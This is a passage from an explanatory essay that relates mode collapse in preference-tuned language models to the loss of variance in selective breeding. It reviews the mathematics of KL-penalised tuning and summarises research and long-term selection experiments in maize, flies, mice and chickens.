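$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[g]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$$

If longer answers tend to score higher, tuning makes answers longer even if no developer wanted that. Both formulas are special cases of the Price equation, which describes change under selection in general.

The reward variance changes at a rate equal to the third central moment of the reward, $\mathbb{E}[(r-\mathbb{E}[r])^3]$, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. When the long tail is on the low side, this moment is negative and the variance falls.

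If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, rewards under the optimal tuned model have the same variance and a mean higher by $\sigma^2/\beta$, so they shift without narrowing. A breeder who applied a cut-off to the same scores would lose variance at once, because a cut-off removes everything below it. Optimal tuning instead reweights outputs in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, which favours the better of two outputs by the same ratio for a given gap in reward, wherever they lie on the scale.

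A model can lose many of its outputs even when the variance of its rewards stays the same. If rewards are normally distributed under the reference model, the tuned model's divergence from it is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Suppose that the reference model spreads its probability evenly over a very large number of outputs and that tuning raises the mean reward by two standard deviations. The divergence is then 2, and the effective number of outputs (the exponential of their entropy, as in the Vendi score) falls by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.

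Rewards also cannot stay normally distributed indefinitely, because a model that writes texts of limited length has a finite number of possible outputs, and so there is a maximum reward. As the mean approaches that maximum, the distribution becomes skewed and the variance falls to zero. For example, if an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model is right with probability $p$, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, the same expression as for a gene with two alleles. On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, the variance is 0.09. It rises to 0.25 when the model is right half the time and falls back to 0.09 at 90%. Tuning can therefore raise the reward variance on hard problems at first, just as selection on a rare favourable allele initially raises genetic variance.

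### Retraining on the outputs that people choose

Selection can also happen without any reward in the training procedure. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens if people pick their favourite outputs and the next model trains on them. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four images per request, and users enlarge the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, and later models may train on them.

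In the mathematical version, the current model produces $K$ candidates and a user picks one, with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$. The next model then learns the distribution of the picks exactly. The expected value of $e^r$ rises each round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward that the first model can reach. The guaranteed gain is therefore proportional to a variance again, this time the variance of the exponentiated reward. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that this variance goes to zero over the rounds while the expected value of $e^r$ goes to its maximum.

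As the number of candidates per choice grows without limit, each round multiplies every output's probability by $e^r$, apart from rescaling. After $t$ rounds the factor is $e^{tr}$, and the resulting distribution is exactly the optimum of KL-penalised tuning with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds of choosing and retraining therefore have the same effect as one tuning run with $\beta = 0.1$, but don't require anyone to specify a reward or a penalty.

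Consider a model with three equally likely outputs whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, again with unlimited candidates:

| Round | Share of output with reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Mean reward | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 1.85 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 95.0% | 1.95 | 0.05 |

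The first round raises mean reward by 0.58, the second by 0.28 and the third by 0.10. Each gain equals the average reward variance during that round, and little variance is left by the third. The response to selection runs out much as it does in a breeding population with a few genes of large effect, although here it takes only three rounds.

The process is slower with fewer candidates per choice. In this example, the first round raises the mean to only 1.27 with two candidates, compared with 1.44 with four. An output's probability can grow by at most a factor of $K$ in one round, because at best the output wins every comparison it enters. Ferbach and colleagues therefore describe a small $K$ as a form of regularisation, a limit on how far training can move the model.

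Their limit theorem bears directly on mode collapse. After many rounds, the model produces only outputs with the top reward, in the same relative proportions as the first model did. If two outputs tie for the highest reward and the first model gave them 30% and 10%, the final model gives them 75% and 25%, because selection doesn't favor either one. However, the theorem assumes unlimited samples in every round, so it leaves out drift.

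Mixing in data from outside the loop limits how far the model moves. Suppose each round trains on $\lambda$ outputs, each chosen from $K$ candidates, for every sample from a fixed reference distribution, such as real data. If $\lambda$ is below $1/(K-1)$, the divergence from the reference never exceeds $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$. With four candidates per choice and one chosen output for every four reference samples, that limit is 1.39. The expected value of $e^r$ still ends up higher than at the start.

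Ferbach's group tested this on an image generator trained on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 through simulated choices. When the reward was a separate classifier's probability that the picture showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it assigned. This reward did not target any class, but the class shares still became more and more unequal as a correlated response, because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others. When two thirds of the training data were real pictures, the shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a while and then levelled off.

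### Keeping only the best of several outputs

Developers often use a stricter rule called best-of-$n$ selection, in which they sample $n$ outputs and keep only the one with the highest score. Users who always enlarge their favorite of four images do the same with $n = 4$.

If scores are normally distributed, the best of four outputs averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the winners' scores have 49% of the original variance. KL-penalised tuning could reach the same mean without reducing the variance of normally distributed scores. If the model learns to reproduce the winners exactly, a second round of best-of-four selection is equivalent to choosing the best of 16 original outputs, and a third to choosing the best of 64. Over the three rounds, the variance falls to 49%, 30% and then 20% of its original value, while the gain per round shrinks from 1.03 original standard deviations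 to 0.74 and then to less than 0.6.

If a breeder chose parents in the same way for a trait with a heritability of 1, the parents would also have 49% of the original variance. But Mendelian sampling would bring the offspring back to about 75%, and the variance would rise further if the breeder stopped selecting. Retraining a model has no equivalent of Mendelian sampling, so the model's outputs vary only as much as the winners it trained on. To restore the lost variance, a developer needs another source, such as a saved copy of the earlier model.

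### Why low reward variance slows training

The variance identity describes where the optimum lies for a given $\beta$, not how long training takes to reach it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out a minimum for that time. Training moves a model's weights along the gradient, the direction in which the objective increases fastest. If the reward barely separates the outputs that the model is likely to produce, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues proved that the higher-order derivatives are then small as well, so the gradient cannot quickly grow during training. The time needed for any fixed gain in reward is at least proportional to

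$$\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is an average over the training prompts for the model as it is before tuning. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times as long. The real time may be longer still, because the formula gives only a lower bound.

The result holds however accurate the reward model is. Accuracy here means the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, regardless of the size of the gaps between their scores. A reward model could therefore rank every pair correctly and still be nearly useless for training, because it gives all the likely outputs almost the same score.

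Razin's group tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used an existing high-quality reward model as the true reward and trained five others on labels from it. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale. The reward variance before tuning had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the training reward over the first pass through the data, and of 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy on the model's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28 with the rise in the true reward, but the negative sign means little because these correlations rest on a handful of reward functions, one of which the researchers built to make the point. Training on the low-variance reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate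 ones. For the first couple of passes, some of the less accurate rewards even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did, although their advantage did not last. With longer training, the true reward can fall while the training reward keeps rising.

Reward variance also depends on the model that produces the outputs. In a second set of tests with several Pythia and Llama models and four public reward models, no reward model was best for every language model. One had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. A breeder can get the same result by selecting strongly on an index that barely correlates with the breeding goal.

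Successful tuning makes a model's outputs less diverse, which makes further tuning harder. Once a model's answers to a prompt all score similarly, that prompt contributes little to the gradient. When an automatic checker scores the answers, a prompt that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contributes nothing. Researchers have also fitted an empirical formula that relates the gain in reward to the loss of policy entropy.

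### Targets that favour one answer

Preference tuning is meant to remove bad answers. Mode collapse is a problem because good answers disappear too, including some as good as those that remain. Three groups of researchers have explained this loss by starting from the same optimum, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and each attributes it to a different part of that formula.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target itself is usually concentrated on one kind of answer, so even perfect training would end there. They compare two outputs under the optimum:

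$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = Q\,e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

Here $Q$ is the ratio of their probabilities in the reference model, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their rewards. The normalising constant $Z$ cancels, so the result depends only on the two outputs. If the reference model gives them equal probability, a difference in reward of 0.1 at $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, makes the one with the higher reward $e^{100}$ (more than $10^{43}$) times as likely as the other. A gap of 0.1 may be smaller than the error of the reward model, but at this setting it is enough that the tuned model would almost never produce the output with the lower reward.

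If the two rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1 at every $\beta$, so tuning leaves the ratio between the two answers as it was in the reference model. For example, if the reference model writes a correct but unusual solution a thousand times less often than the standard one, the tuned model does too. Weakening the penalty does not change this, because the ratio does not depend on $\beta$.

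When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, exactly one value of $\beta$ makes the two outputs equally likely. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, a familiar answer earns a reward of 0.75 and a less familiar one earns 1.0. The reference model gives the familiar answer about 6.7 times the probability of the other, and the two become equally likely at $\beta = 0.132$. At 0.15, the familiar answer is still slightly more likely. At 0.10, the less familiar answer is almost twice as likely as the familiar one, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. A developer would have to find a narrow range of $\beta$ to keep both, and with thousands of prompts no single value will suit every pair of answers. GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards of good answers so that they are equally likely at the optimum, which is one of the methods that limit loss during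 selection.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to print either 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across many penalty strengths and repeated runs, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one of the runs that used the ordinary KL penalty. In most runs that answer was 1, which the base model already favoured.

This experiment clearly shows collapse, but it does not fit their formula well. The two answers earn the same reward, so the optimum keeps them in the base model's proportions. Unless the base model almost never printed 2, the optimum includes both numbers. Even a strong preference for 1 in the base model could not explain the runs that settled on 2. Genetic drift is a more likely explanation. Each update uses a limited batch of outputs, and a batch that happens to contain more correct 1s than correct 2s will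 raise the probability of 1 further. A weak penalty does little to pull the model back toward the base model's proportions. A neutral allele in a small herd reaches fixation in the same way, most often when it starts out common. If this is right, a concentrated optimum is sufficient for collapse but not necessary.

### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) aim instead for a model whose answers match the split in people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea, the model should suggest coffee 60% of the time. Reward maximisation without a penalty cannot do this, because even if only 51% of raters prefer coffee, coffee has the slightly higher reward and the best policy is always to suggest it.

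With the KL penalty, the reference model's habits enter the result. In the usual model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that raters prefer one answer to another are $e^{r_1 - r_2}$. At $\beta = 1$, the tuned model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. The raters' odds for coffee are 1.5 if 60% prefer it:

| Coffee/tea in the reference model | Coffee/tea after tuning |
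|---|---|
| 50/50 | 60/40 |
| 90/10 | 93/7 |
| 10/90 | 14/86 |

Only an even reference model gives the result that Xiao's group wants. In the last row, the tuned model mostly suggests tea, against the wishes of most raters. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of zero or close to zero, the tuned model does too, almost regardless of the reward. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. They stress that it happens even with an oracle reward, which represents the raters' preferences perfectly, and that replacing the KL penalty with another divergence of the same general family does not prevent it.

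A smaller $\beta$ reduces the influence of the reference model but exaggerates the majority's preference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the raters' odds of 1.5 are raised to the tenth power, which gives about 58, so even a 50/50 reference model ends up at 98/2. Under this objective, no single $\beta$ reproduces the raters' proportions for every reference model.

As evidence that reference models are this lopsided, Xiao's group sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The probability of one response relative to the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward models gave much less extreme probabilities. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so falls steeply with length. If every token has a probability of one half, a response with 20 extra tokens is about a million times less likely. Xiao's group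 suspects that length explains part of the pattern. There are also many more possible long responses than short ones, and a common view can be spread over thousands of individually improbable wordings. Measuring preference collapse in the coffee and tea example would require adding up the probabilities of all the responses that recommend the same drink.

Removing the reference model also causes problems. Xiao's group replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which in theory makes the model's preferences match the raters' exactly. But the tuned OPT-1.3B wrote unnatural text, with a perplexity (a measure that is low for predictable text) of more than 2,300, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. The group got readable text by applying the bonus only to outputs that are reasonably likely under the reference model. This version matched the reward model's preferences better than the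 KL penalty did, but at $\beta = 1$ its best setting for Llama-2-7B had a lower output entropy, 0.79 against 1.05. A model can therefore match the raters' proportions more closely and still produce less varied text.

### Typicality bias in raters

The third explanation attributes the narrowing to the ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people systematically prefer familiar text, even when it is no better. Psychologists have found that people come to like what they see often and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. A reward model trained on human comparisons will learn this preference.

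The base model's own probabilities, which come from pretraining, are a convenient measure of how typical a text is. Zhang's group model the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

plus noise, where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

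Among answers of equal quality, the tuned model's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities raised to the power $\gamma$. With unbiased raters, $\gamma$ is 1 and the proportions stay the same. Any positive bias makes common answers more common, as lowering the sampling temperature does. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 6. A reference model that splits 60/40 between two equally good jokes then becomes a tuned model that splits

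$$\frac{0.6^6}{0.6^6 + 0.4^6} = 0.92$$

to 0.08, or 92/8. The raters may have had only a mild preference for the familiar joke, but dividing it by a small $\beta$ turns it into a large difference in probability.

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang's group used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, which gave 6,874 pairs. The response that was more typical, as measured by a base model, tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was $0.57 \pm 0.07$ with one base model and $0.65 \pm 0.07$ with another.

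The bias seems real, but these numbers do not show that it is strong enough to explain collapse in long answers. *Verbalized Sampling* estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula for $\gamma$ uses the log-probability of the whole output. The two are the same for a one-token answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a per-token bias of 0.57 at $\beta = 0.1$ gives an exponent of only about 1.06 on the probability of the whole text. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearly written response may be both more typical and more helpful than an awkward one with the same facts, and a rater who prefers it is not biased.

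### Where the explanations disagree

Researchers disagree most sharply over the KL penalty. Xiao's group argues that it causes the bias. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and the penalty only works against it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* goes further, offering a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse because the optimum gives nonzero probability to every output the reference model can produce.

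Much of this disagreement comes from what the researchers compare the tuned model with. The KL term preserves variety compared with tuning without a penalty, but it preserves the reference model's imbalances compared with an even spread over good answers or with the proportions of the raters' preferences. The proof about nonzero probabilities is correct but uses a very weak definition of diversity, which even a probability of $10^{-43}$ satisfies. GX-Chen's group require every high-reward output to have a high probability, which is closer to what a user who asks for ten story ideas would want.

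Researchers also disagree about the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the tuned model's outputs. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs, so it heavily penalises the tuned model for no longer producing outputs the reference model often produced. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, see the reverse KL penalty as a central constraint on exploration because it ties the model to its reference. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, consider the choice central to the problem and neglected. They report that other divergences improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. GX-Chen's group hold that the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards matter much more than the direction.

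Their own formula for the forward KL optimum suggests that both sides are partly right. Under this penalty, an output's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\Lambda - r)$, where $\Lambda$ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and $\beta = 0.001$, the better one becomes $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other under reverse KL, but only about 200 times as likely under forward KL. The forward KL model still gives the better answer 99.5% of the time, so a user would call it collapsed. But a developer who samples hundreds of answers per problem would often find the second one, and pass@k with a large $k$ can reflect that difference. Neither penalty makes a rare answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward, because both formulas preserve the reference model's ratio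 between them.

Whether the data or the algorithm causes the collapse depends partly on what a "perfect reward" means. Xiao's oracle reward reproduces what raters prefer, including any taste for familiar text. Under the typicality account, such a reward would also fail to prevent collapse, though the reason is that the raters are biased. If the reward measured true quality instead, typicality bias would disappear and $\gamma$ would return to 1. The reference model's imbalances would remain, so cleaner ratings would solve only part of the problem.

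Training with automatic checkers is a better way to separate the explanations. A program that tests whether a sum is right does not favor familiar wording, so typicality bias in raters cannot explain a loss of variety during that kind of training. In the experiment with 1 and 2, the outputs collapsed without any human raters. Creative writing has no such checker, and many answers are about equally good, so a small bias in the ratings can decide between them. Typicality bias is therefore a plausible contributor to repetitive jokes but a poor general explanation for the loss of variety. *Verbalized Sampling* describes the bias as worsening the algorithmic causes, although it also calls the bias fundamental. Its proposed remedy, prompting for several answers with their probabilities, relies on variety that the tuned model still has.

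None of the three explanations implies that every tuned model must be too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares how similar a model's outputs are to one another with how similar the texts it is supposed to imitate are to one another, and finds that some models are more varied than their target. It also finds that the biggest loss of diversity occurs during supervised fine-tuning in some model families and during direct preference optimisation in others. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers uses neither a reward nor a KL penalty, so the formula for $\pi^*$ does not cover losses at that stage. Their nearest equivalent in breeding is a founder effect, the loss of variety when a new population starts from a few individuals, before selection on their descendants begins.

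## Long-term selection experiments in maize, flies, mice and chickens

In a selection experiment, researchers choose parents by a fixed rule for dozens of generations and record how the population changes. They can keep an unselected control line, start several lines from the same founders, or reverse the direction of selection partway through. These comparisons separate the effect of selection from the effects of feed, weather and chance. But the experiments are small, and most of the lines in this section had 20 to 200 parents per generation and a single selection goal. Commercial breeders select on many traits at once and can bring in outside stock, so the experiments can show what makes variance fall but not how long a commercial programme can keep improving its animals.

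### Illinois maize

In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the University of Illinois, analysed 163 ears of the maize variety Burr's White. He founded four strains from the ears with the most oil, the least oil, the most protein and the least protein. Hopkins and his successors planted seed from about the best fifth of the ears each year, most recently 12 out of 60 (Dudley 2007, *From Means to QTL*).

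Burr's White maize started with 4.7% oil and 10.9% protein. After about 100 generations of selection, the high-oil strain had 22.4% oil and the high-protein strain had 26.9% protein, far beyond anything known in unselected maize. The low strains had fallen to 0.8% oil and 5.1% protein by 1947, according to *Illinois chemical strains*, a short note on the experiment. Neither fell further after generation 76.

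The high-oil strain gained 0.22 percentage points per generation over the first nine generations and 0.16 between generations 59 and 100. Its realised heritability (the response divided by the selection differential) dropped more steeply, from 0.50 to 0.08. The gain fell less because ears in the high strains had come to differ more from one another, so the best fifth was further above the average.

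Drift theory predicts that the strains should have lost most of their genetic variance. Dudley puts the inbreeding coefficient of every strain above 0.8 by generation 70, which implies an effective population size of about 22 at most. Robertson's limit on the total response would then be 44 times the response in the first generation, or roughly 10 percentage points of oil, but the high-oil strain gained almost 18. Drift should also have halved the remaining genetic variance between generations 69 and 98, yet field estimates showed no significant change in either high strain. These estimates are imprecise and could miss a moderate fall, but the total gain is harder to reconcile with drift theory.

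Reversing selection tests more directly whether a strain still has variation to select on. If every allele that affects protein had reached fixation, planting the lowest-protein ears of the high-protein strain would change nothing. The researchers reversed selection in all four strains after 48 generations, and all four eventually responded. *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels* (Heller, 2018) reports that the reversed high-protein strain no longer overlapped with its parent strain within 12 cycles, and by cycle 31 had about as little protein as the original low-protein strain. The reversed low-protein strain was still gaining 0.18 percentage points of protein per cycle after 66 cycles, matching the original high-protein strain's average rate up to 1977. The strains kept this variation even though, by the 17th cycle, each original strain traced back through its mothers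 to a single ear. Many plants had supplied pollen, however.

Heller's group repeated the test from cycle 100 of the high-protein strain, using two new reversed lines, the first replicates in the experiment's history. Protein fell by 0.68 percentage points per cycle in one line and by 1.28 in the other. It also fell by 0.29 in the strain still under selection for high protein, which shows how much soil, weather and measuring instruments can matter. DNA from the faster line suggests an accidental cross with the older reversed strain, so the slower line is the better evidence.

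Accidents of this kind can look like a sudden release of genetic variance. A different reversed line had shown no progress for 16 cycles when, in 2008, nine ears had far more protein than any before them. Heller thought a mix-up of seed or pollen was more likely than a mutation and restarted the line from stored 2006 seed.

Selection raised the protein percentage without making the maize more nutritious. Most of the extra protein is zein, which lacks several essential amino acids. When Heller compared the strains in 2015, the 30 plants with the most nitrogen in their grain all came from a line with a lower protein concentration and a higher yield.

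### Population size and selection intensity in fruit flies

Jones, Frankham and Barker (1968) tested Robertson's limit in *The effects of population size and selection intensity* by selecting fruit flies for more abdominal bristles over 50 generations. They bred from 10, 20 or 40 pairs of parents, chosen from the top 10%, 20% or 40% of flies, and kept unselected controls.

Total response generally increased with the product of population size and selection intensity, as Robertson had predicted. Frankham, Jones and Barker's *Effects of population size and selection intensity* describes the first 12 generations, in which stricter selection clearly produced more response but larger populations showed only a slight advantage. This also fits the theory, because drift removes variance gradually.

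The clearest evidence for an effect of population size came after 16 generations, when the researchers split off sublines with fewer parents but the same selection intensity. The sublines immediately fell behind their parent lines and gained much less afterwards. The infinitesimal model predicts a slower separation, since a line bred from ten pairs loses only about 2.5% of its variance to drift per generation. A few genes of large effect could explain the speed, because a small sample can lose an important allele in a single generation. Jones and his colleagues took a similar view of the whole experiment, in which replicate lines often differed, response came in irregular waves, and much of it seemed to come from a few genes or gene combinations.

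The experiment is less conclusive about how many animals a breeder should keep from a fixed number measured. Frankham (1977), in *Optimum selection intensities in artificial selection programmes*, compared the results with the proportions that are optimal under Robertson's theory. Six of seven rankings matched the predictions for programmes that were short relative to the number of flies, but none of the five did for longer programmes.

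Among the lines with 200 flies scored per generation, for example, keeping 20% should in theory have given the largest response by generation 50. Instead, the lines that kept 10% responded most, followed by the 40% lines and then the 20% lines. But the predicted advantage of the 20% lines over the 10% lines was only about 13%, which the variation among replicates could easily hide. Frankham preferred the explanation that strict selection shrinks the effective population size more than the theory had assumed, to about 45% of the number of parents when the top 10% breed and 79% when the top 40% do. This helps explain why the 40% lines did well, but not why the 10% lines came first, since it would have put them last.

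Jones (1969), in *Effects of Artificial Selection on Rates of Inbreeding in Populations of Drosophila*, measured this shrinkage directly in three lines. Effective population size was generally lowest while a line was responding fastest to selection. In some generations, a few families supplied much of the genetic variation found five generations later.

Larger populations matched the theory more closely. *Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations of Drosophila* followed six lines of 50 pairs each for 86 to 89 generations, again keeping 20%. Response continued for at least 75 generations and averaged more than 36 additive genetic standard deviations, or 51 times the first generation's response. If the effective size was about 65, in line with Frankham's ratio for this selection intensity, Robertson's theory predicts about 64 times the first response by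 then, leaving out the Bulmer effect. The observed response is reasonably close to this prediction, given that the theory reduces a whole genome to one number.

### Dummerstorf mice and Virginia chickens

Geneticists can look for the missing variation directly by sequencing DNA. The longest selection experiment in mice began in 1969 at Dummerstorf, Germany, with a founder population from four inbred and four outbred strains. *Genomic characterization of the world's longest selection experiment in mouse* (Palma-Vera, Reyer and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for five selected lines. Each line had 60 to 100 breeding pairs for most of its history, compared with 125 to 200 in the unselected control.

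| Line | Selected for | Size of trait relative to start | Pairs that refounded the line in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUK | Size and weight of first litter | 2 times | 19 |
| DUC | Size and weight of first litter | 2 times | 24 |
| DU6 | Body mass at 42 days | 3 times | 7 |
| DU6P | Protein mass at 42 days | 2 times | 19 |
| DUhLB | Running distance on a treadmill | 3 times | 22 |

Palma-Vera's group sequenced 25 mice from each selected line and 25 controls. In the selected lines, 57.5% to 81.5% of the DNA sites they studied had become fixed, while more than 75% still varied in the control. Long stretches in which a mouse's two gene copies matched covered 65% to 78% of the genome in the selected lines and 45% in the control. The selected traits had not declined despite this loss of diversity.

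Drift also contributes to the difference. Under drift alone, a line with an effective size of 120 would keep about 47% of its heterozygosity after 180 generations, while a control with an effective size of 400 would keep about 80%. The 2011 move to a new building added another bottleneck, with 55 control pairs founding the new colony. One generation with seven pairs removes only about 4% of heterozygosity, but it can eliminate many rare alleles. Without DNA from the founders or complete pedigrees, the researchers could not reliably separate the effects of selection from those of drift.

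The two fertility lines, DUK and DUC, are the closest to replicates. Both now average more than 20 pups in the first litter, but their physiology differs. DUK females have ovarian follicles with several eggs, while DUC females have more progesterone, a pregnancy hormone. DUK females produce an average of 5.8 litters in a lifetime and DUC females only 2.7. The two lines also differ genetically from each other about as much as they do from lines selected for other traits. Selection can therefore produce the same score from different genes, and preserving one line would not preserve the variation in the other.

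Palma-Vera and colleagues describe the selected mice as generally healthy, except for the body-mass line, which they describe as obese. The other lines also changed in unwanted ways. *Lower Plasmatic Levels of Saturated Fatty Acids* reports that mice in both fertility lines became heavier. According to *Dampened HPG axis activity and altered ovarian gene transcription*, breeders included litter weight in the selection index for the first 162 generations of one fertility line so that pups would not become smaller and weaker as litter size increased.

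The Virginia chicken experiment began in 1957 with a cross of seven partly inbred White Plymouth Rock lines. Breeders then selected one line for high body weight at 56 days and another for low weight. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* reports an eightfold difference between the lines after 40 generations and a sixteenfold difference after 57. Variation lasted this long under a mating scheme meant to limit inbreeding, which *Bidirectional Selection for Body Weight on Standing Genetic Variation* describes.

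After 50 generations, about 100 regions of the genome were fixed for different alleles in the heavy and light lines. *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens* argues that both alleles were probably present in the founders, because a new mutation would rarely produce this pattern. Drift can also fix different alleles in two lines, so the pattern does not prove that every region affects weight. Later tests linked many of the regions to body weight, so variation inherited from the founders was a major source of the response.

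### Why response lasted so long

The Illinois results are surprising partly because of the scale used to measure them. The breeder's equation treats an allele as adding a fixed amount to a trait. If alleles instead raise oil content by a fixed percentage, each has a larger absolute effect in an oilier kernel. On a percentage scale, the high-oil strain gained about 4% per generation at first, and Robertson's limit is a five- to sixfold increase. The actual increase was nearly fivefold. As oil and protein rose in the early generations, the spread among ears grew in absolute terms but shrank relative to the mean, as expected if selection was slowly using up variation.

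The best general explanation is that many genes affect these traits. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions contributed to the difference in oil between the high and low strains, and none accounted for more than 2% of it. Dudley estimated that favourable alleles for oil had a frequency of only 20% to 25% in Burr's White. Selection at first raises the variance that such uncommon alleles contribute. With enough genes at different stages, some can contribute more variance while others approach fixation. The evidence from Virginia's chickens also supports this explanation, though some traits, such as bristle number in flies, depend more heavily on a few genes.

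New mutations can produce a response. Lopez and Lopez-Fanjul, in *Spontaneous mutation for a quantitative trait in Drosophila melanogaster*, started from flies with no genetic variation and selected 40 lines for 47 generations. Twenty-five responded, most through a single mutation with an effect of more than 0.3 phenotypic standard deviations. This is far less than the 36 additive genetic standard deviations that the large outbred lines gained. Hill also noted that experiments using X-rays to create extra mutations had produced little or no additional gain.

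In the Illinois maize experiment, mutation probably contributed less than the original variation. The running example from the theory section has the same initial heritability and selection intensity as the high-oil strain. With an effective population size of 22 and the mutation rate measured in flies, mutation would eventually sustain about 6% of the example's initial response. But between generations 59 and 100, the high-oil strain was still responding at about 70% of its initial rate in percentage points, or a fifth on the proportional scale.

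That calculation would underestimate mutation if maize traits gain new variance faster than fly bristles do. *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* found signs of unusually high mutational variance in highly inbred maize selected for flowering time, and one useful allele of large effect that was already present. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* also describes flour beetles that kept getting heavier over 130 generations while their genetic variance fell only slightly. New mutations were the best explanation for this pattern.

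In the running example, offsetting alleles hide only a quarter of the original additive variance (the Bulmer effect), which seems too little to sustain a century of response. Tight linkage can hide more, especially in flies, which have four pairs of chromosomes and no crossing over in males. The later release of that variation could contribute to the waves of response that Jones and colleagues saw, though the genes of large effect that they emphasize would also explain the waves.

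Selection can also uncover variation through epistasis, in which one gene's effect depends on another. An allele that had no effect in the original population may become useful after other genes change. Dudley considers epistasis important because crosses between the high- and low-oil strains contained less oil than the average of their parents. This result is weak evidence by itself, because alleles that each change oil content by a percentage, rather than a fixed amount, would produce the same shortfall. But crosses between the high-oil strain and its reversed descendant had more oil than the average of their parents, which percentage effects do not explain.

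A better environment can increase the effect of existing genetic differences. When the Illinois researchers began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the high-protein strain's response to selection nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points per cycle. The fertiliser presumably gave plants with better alleles enough nitrogen to express their advantage.

### Plateaus with variance remaining

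A response to selection can stop because a trait reaches a physical limit. The low-oil strain had so little oil that the measuring method could no longer detect it, and both low strains germinated poorly. Hill suggests that the low-protein strain had reached the minimum a viable seed needs. The plateau does not show that this strain had lost all its useful alleles, because a strain descended from it and selected for higher protein kept gaining protein for decades.

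Natural selection can also stop a population from responding to artificial selection. Frankham reports that many of the selected fly lines contained recessive lethal alleles at high frequencies, and some of these alleles appeared to increase bristle number. Suppose an allele adds bristles in a single copy but kills a fly that inherits two. The breeder chooses carriers, but when they mate, a quarter of their offspring die and two thirds of the survivors are carriers again. Repeating this selection doesn't raise the mean, but genetic variance remains because carriers and non-carriers still differ. If selection stops, the mean falls as the lethal allele becomes rarer. If selection is reversed, the mean falls much faster because the breeder chooses flies without the allele. Some of the fly lines combined high variance with a large decline when selection stopped and a strong response when it was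 reversed.

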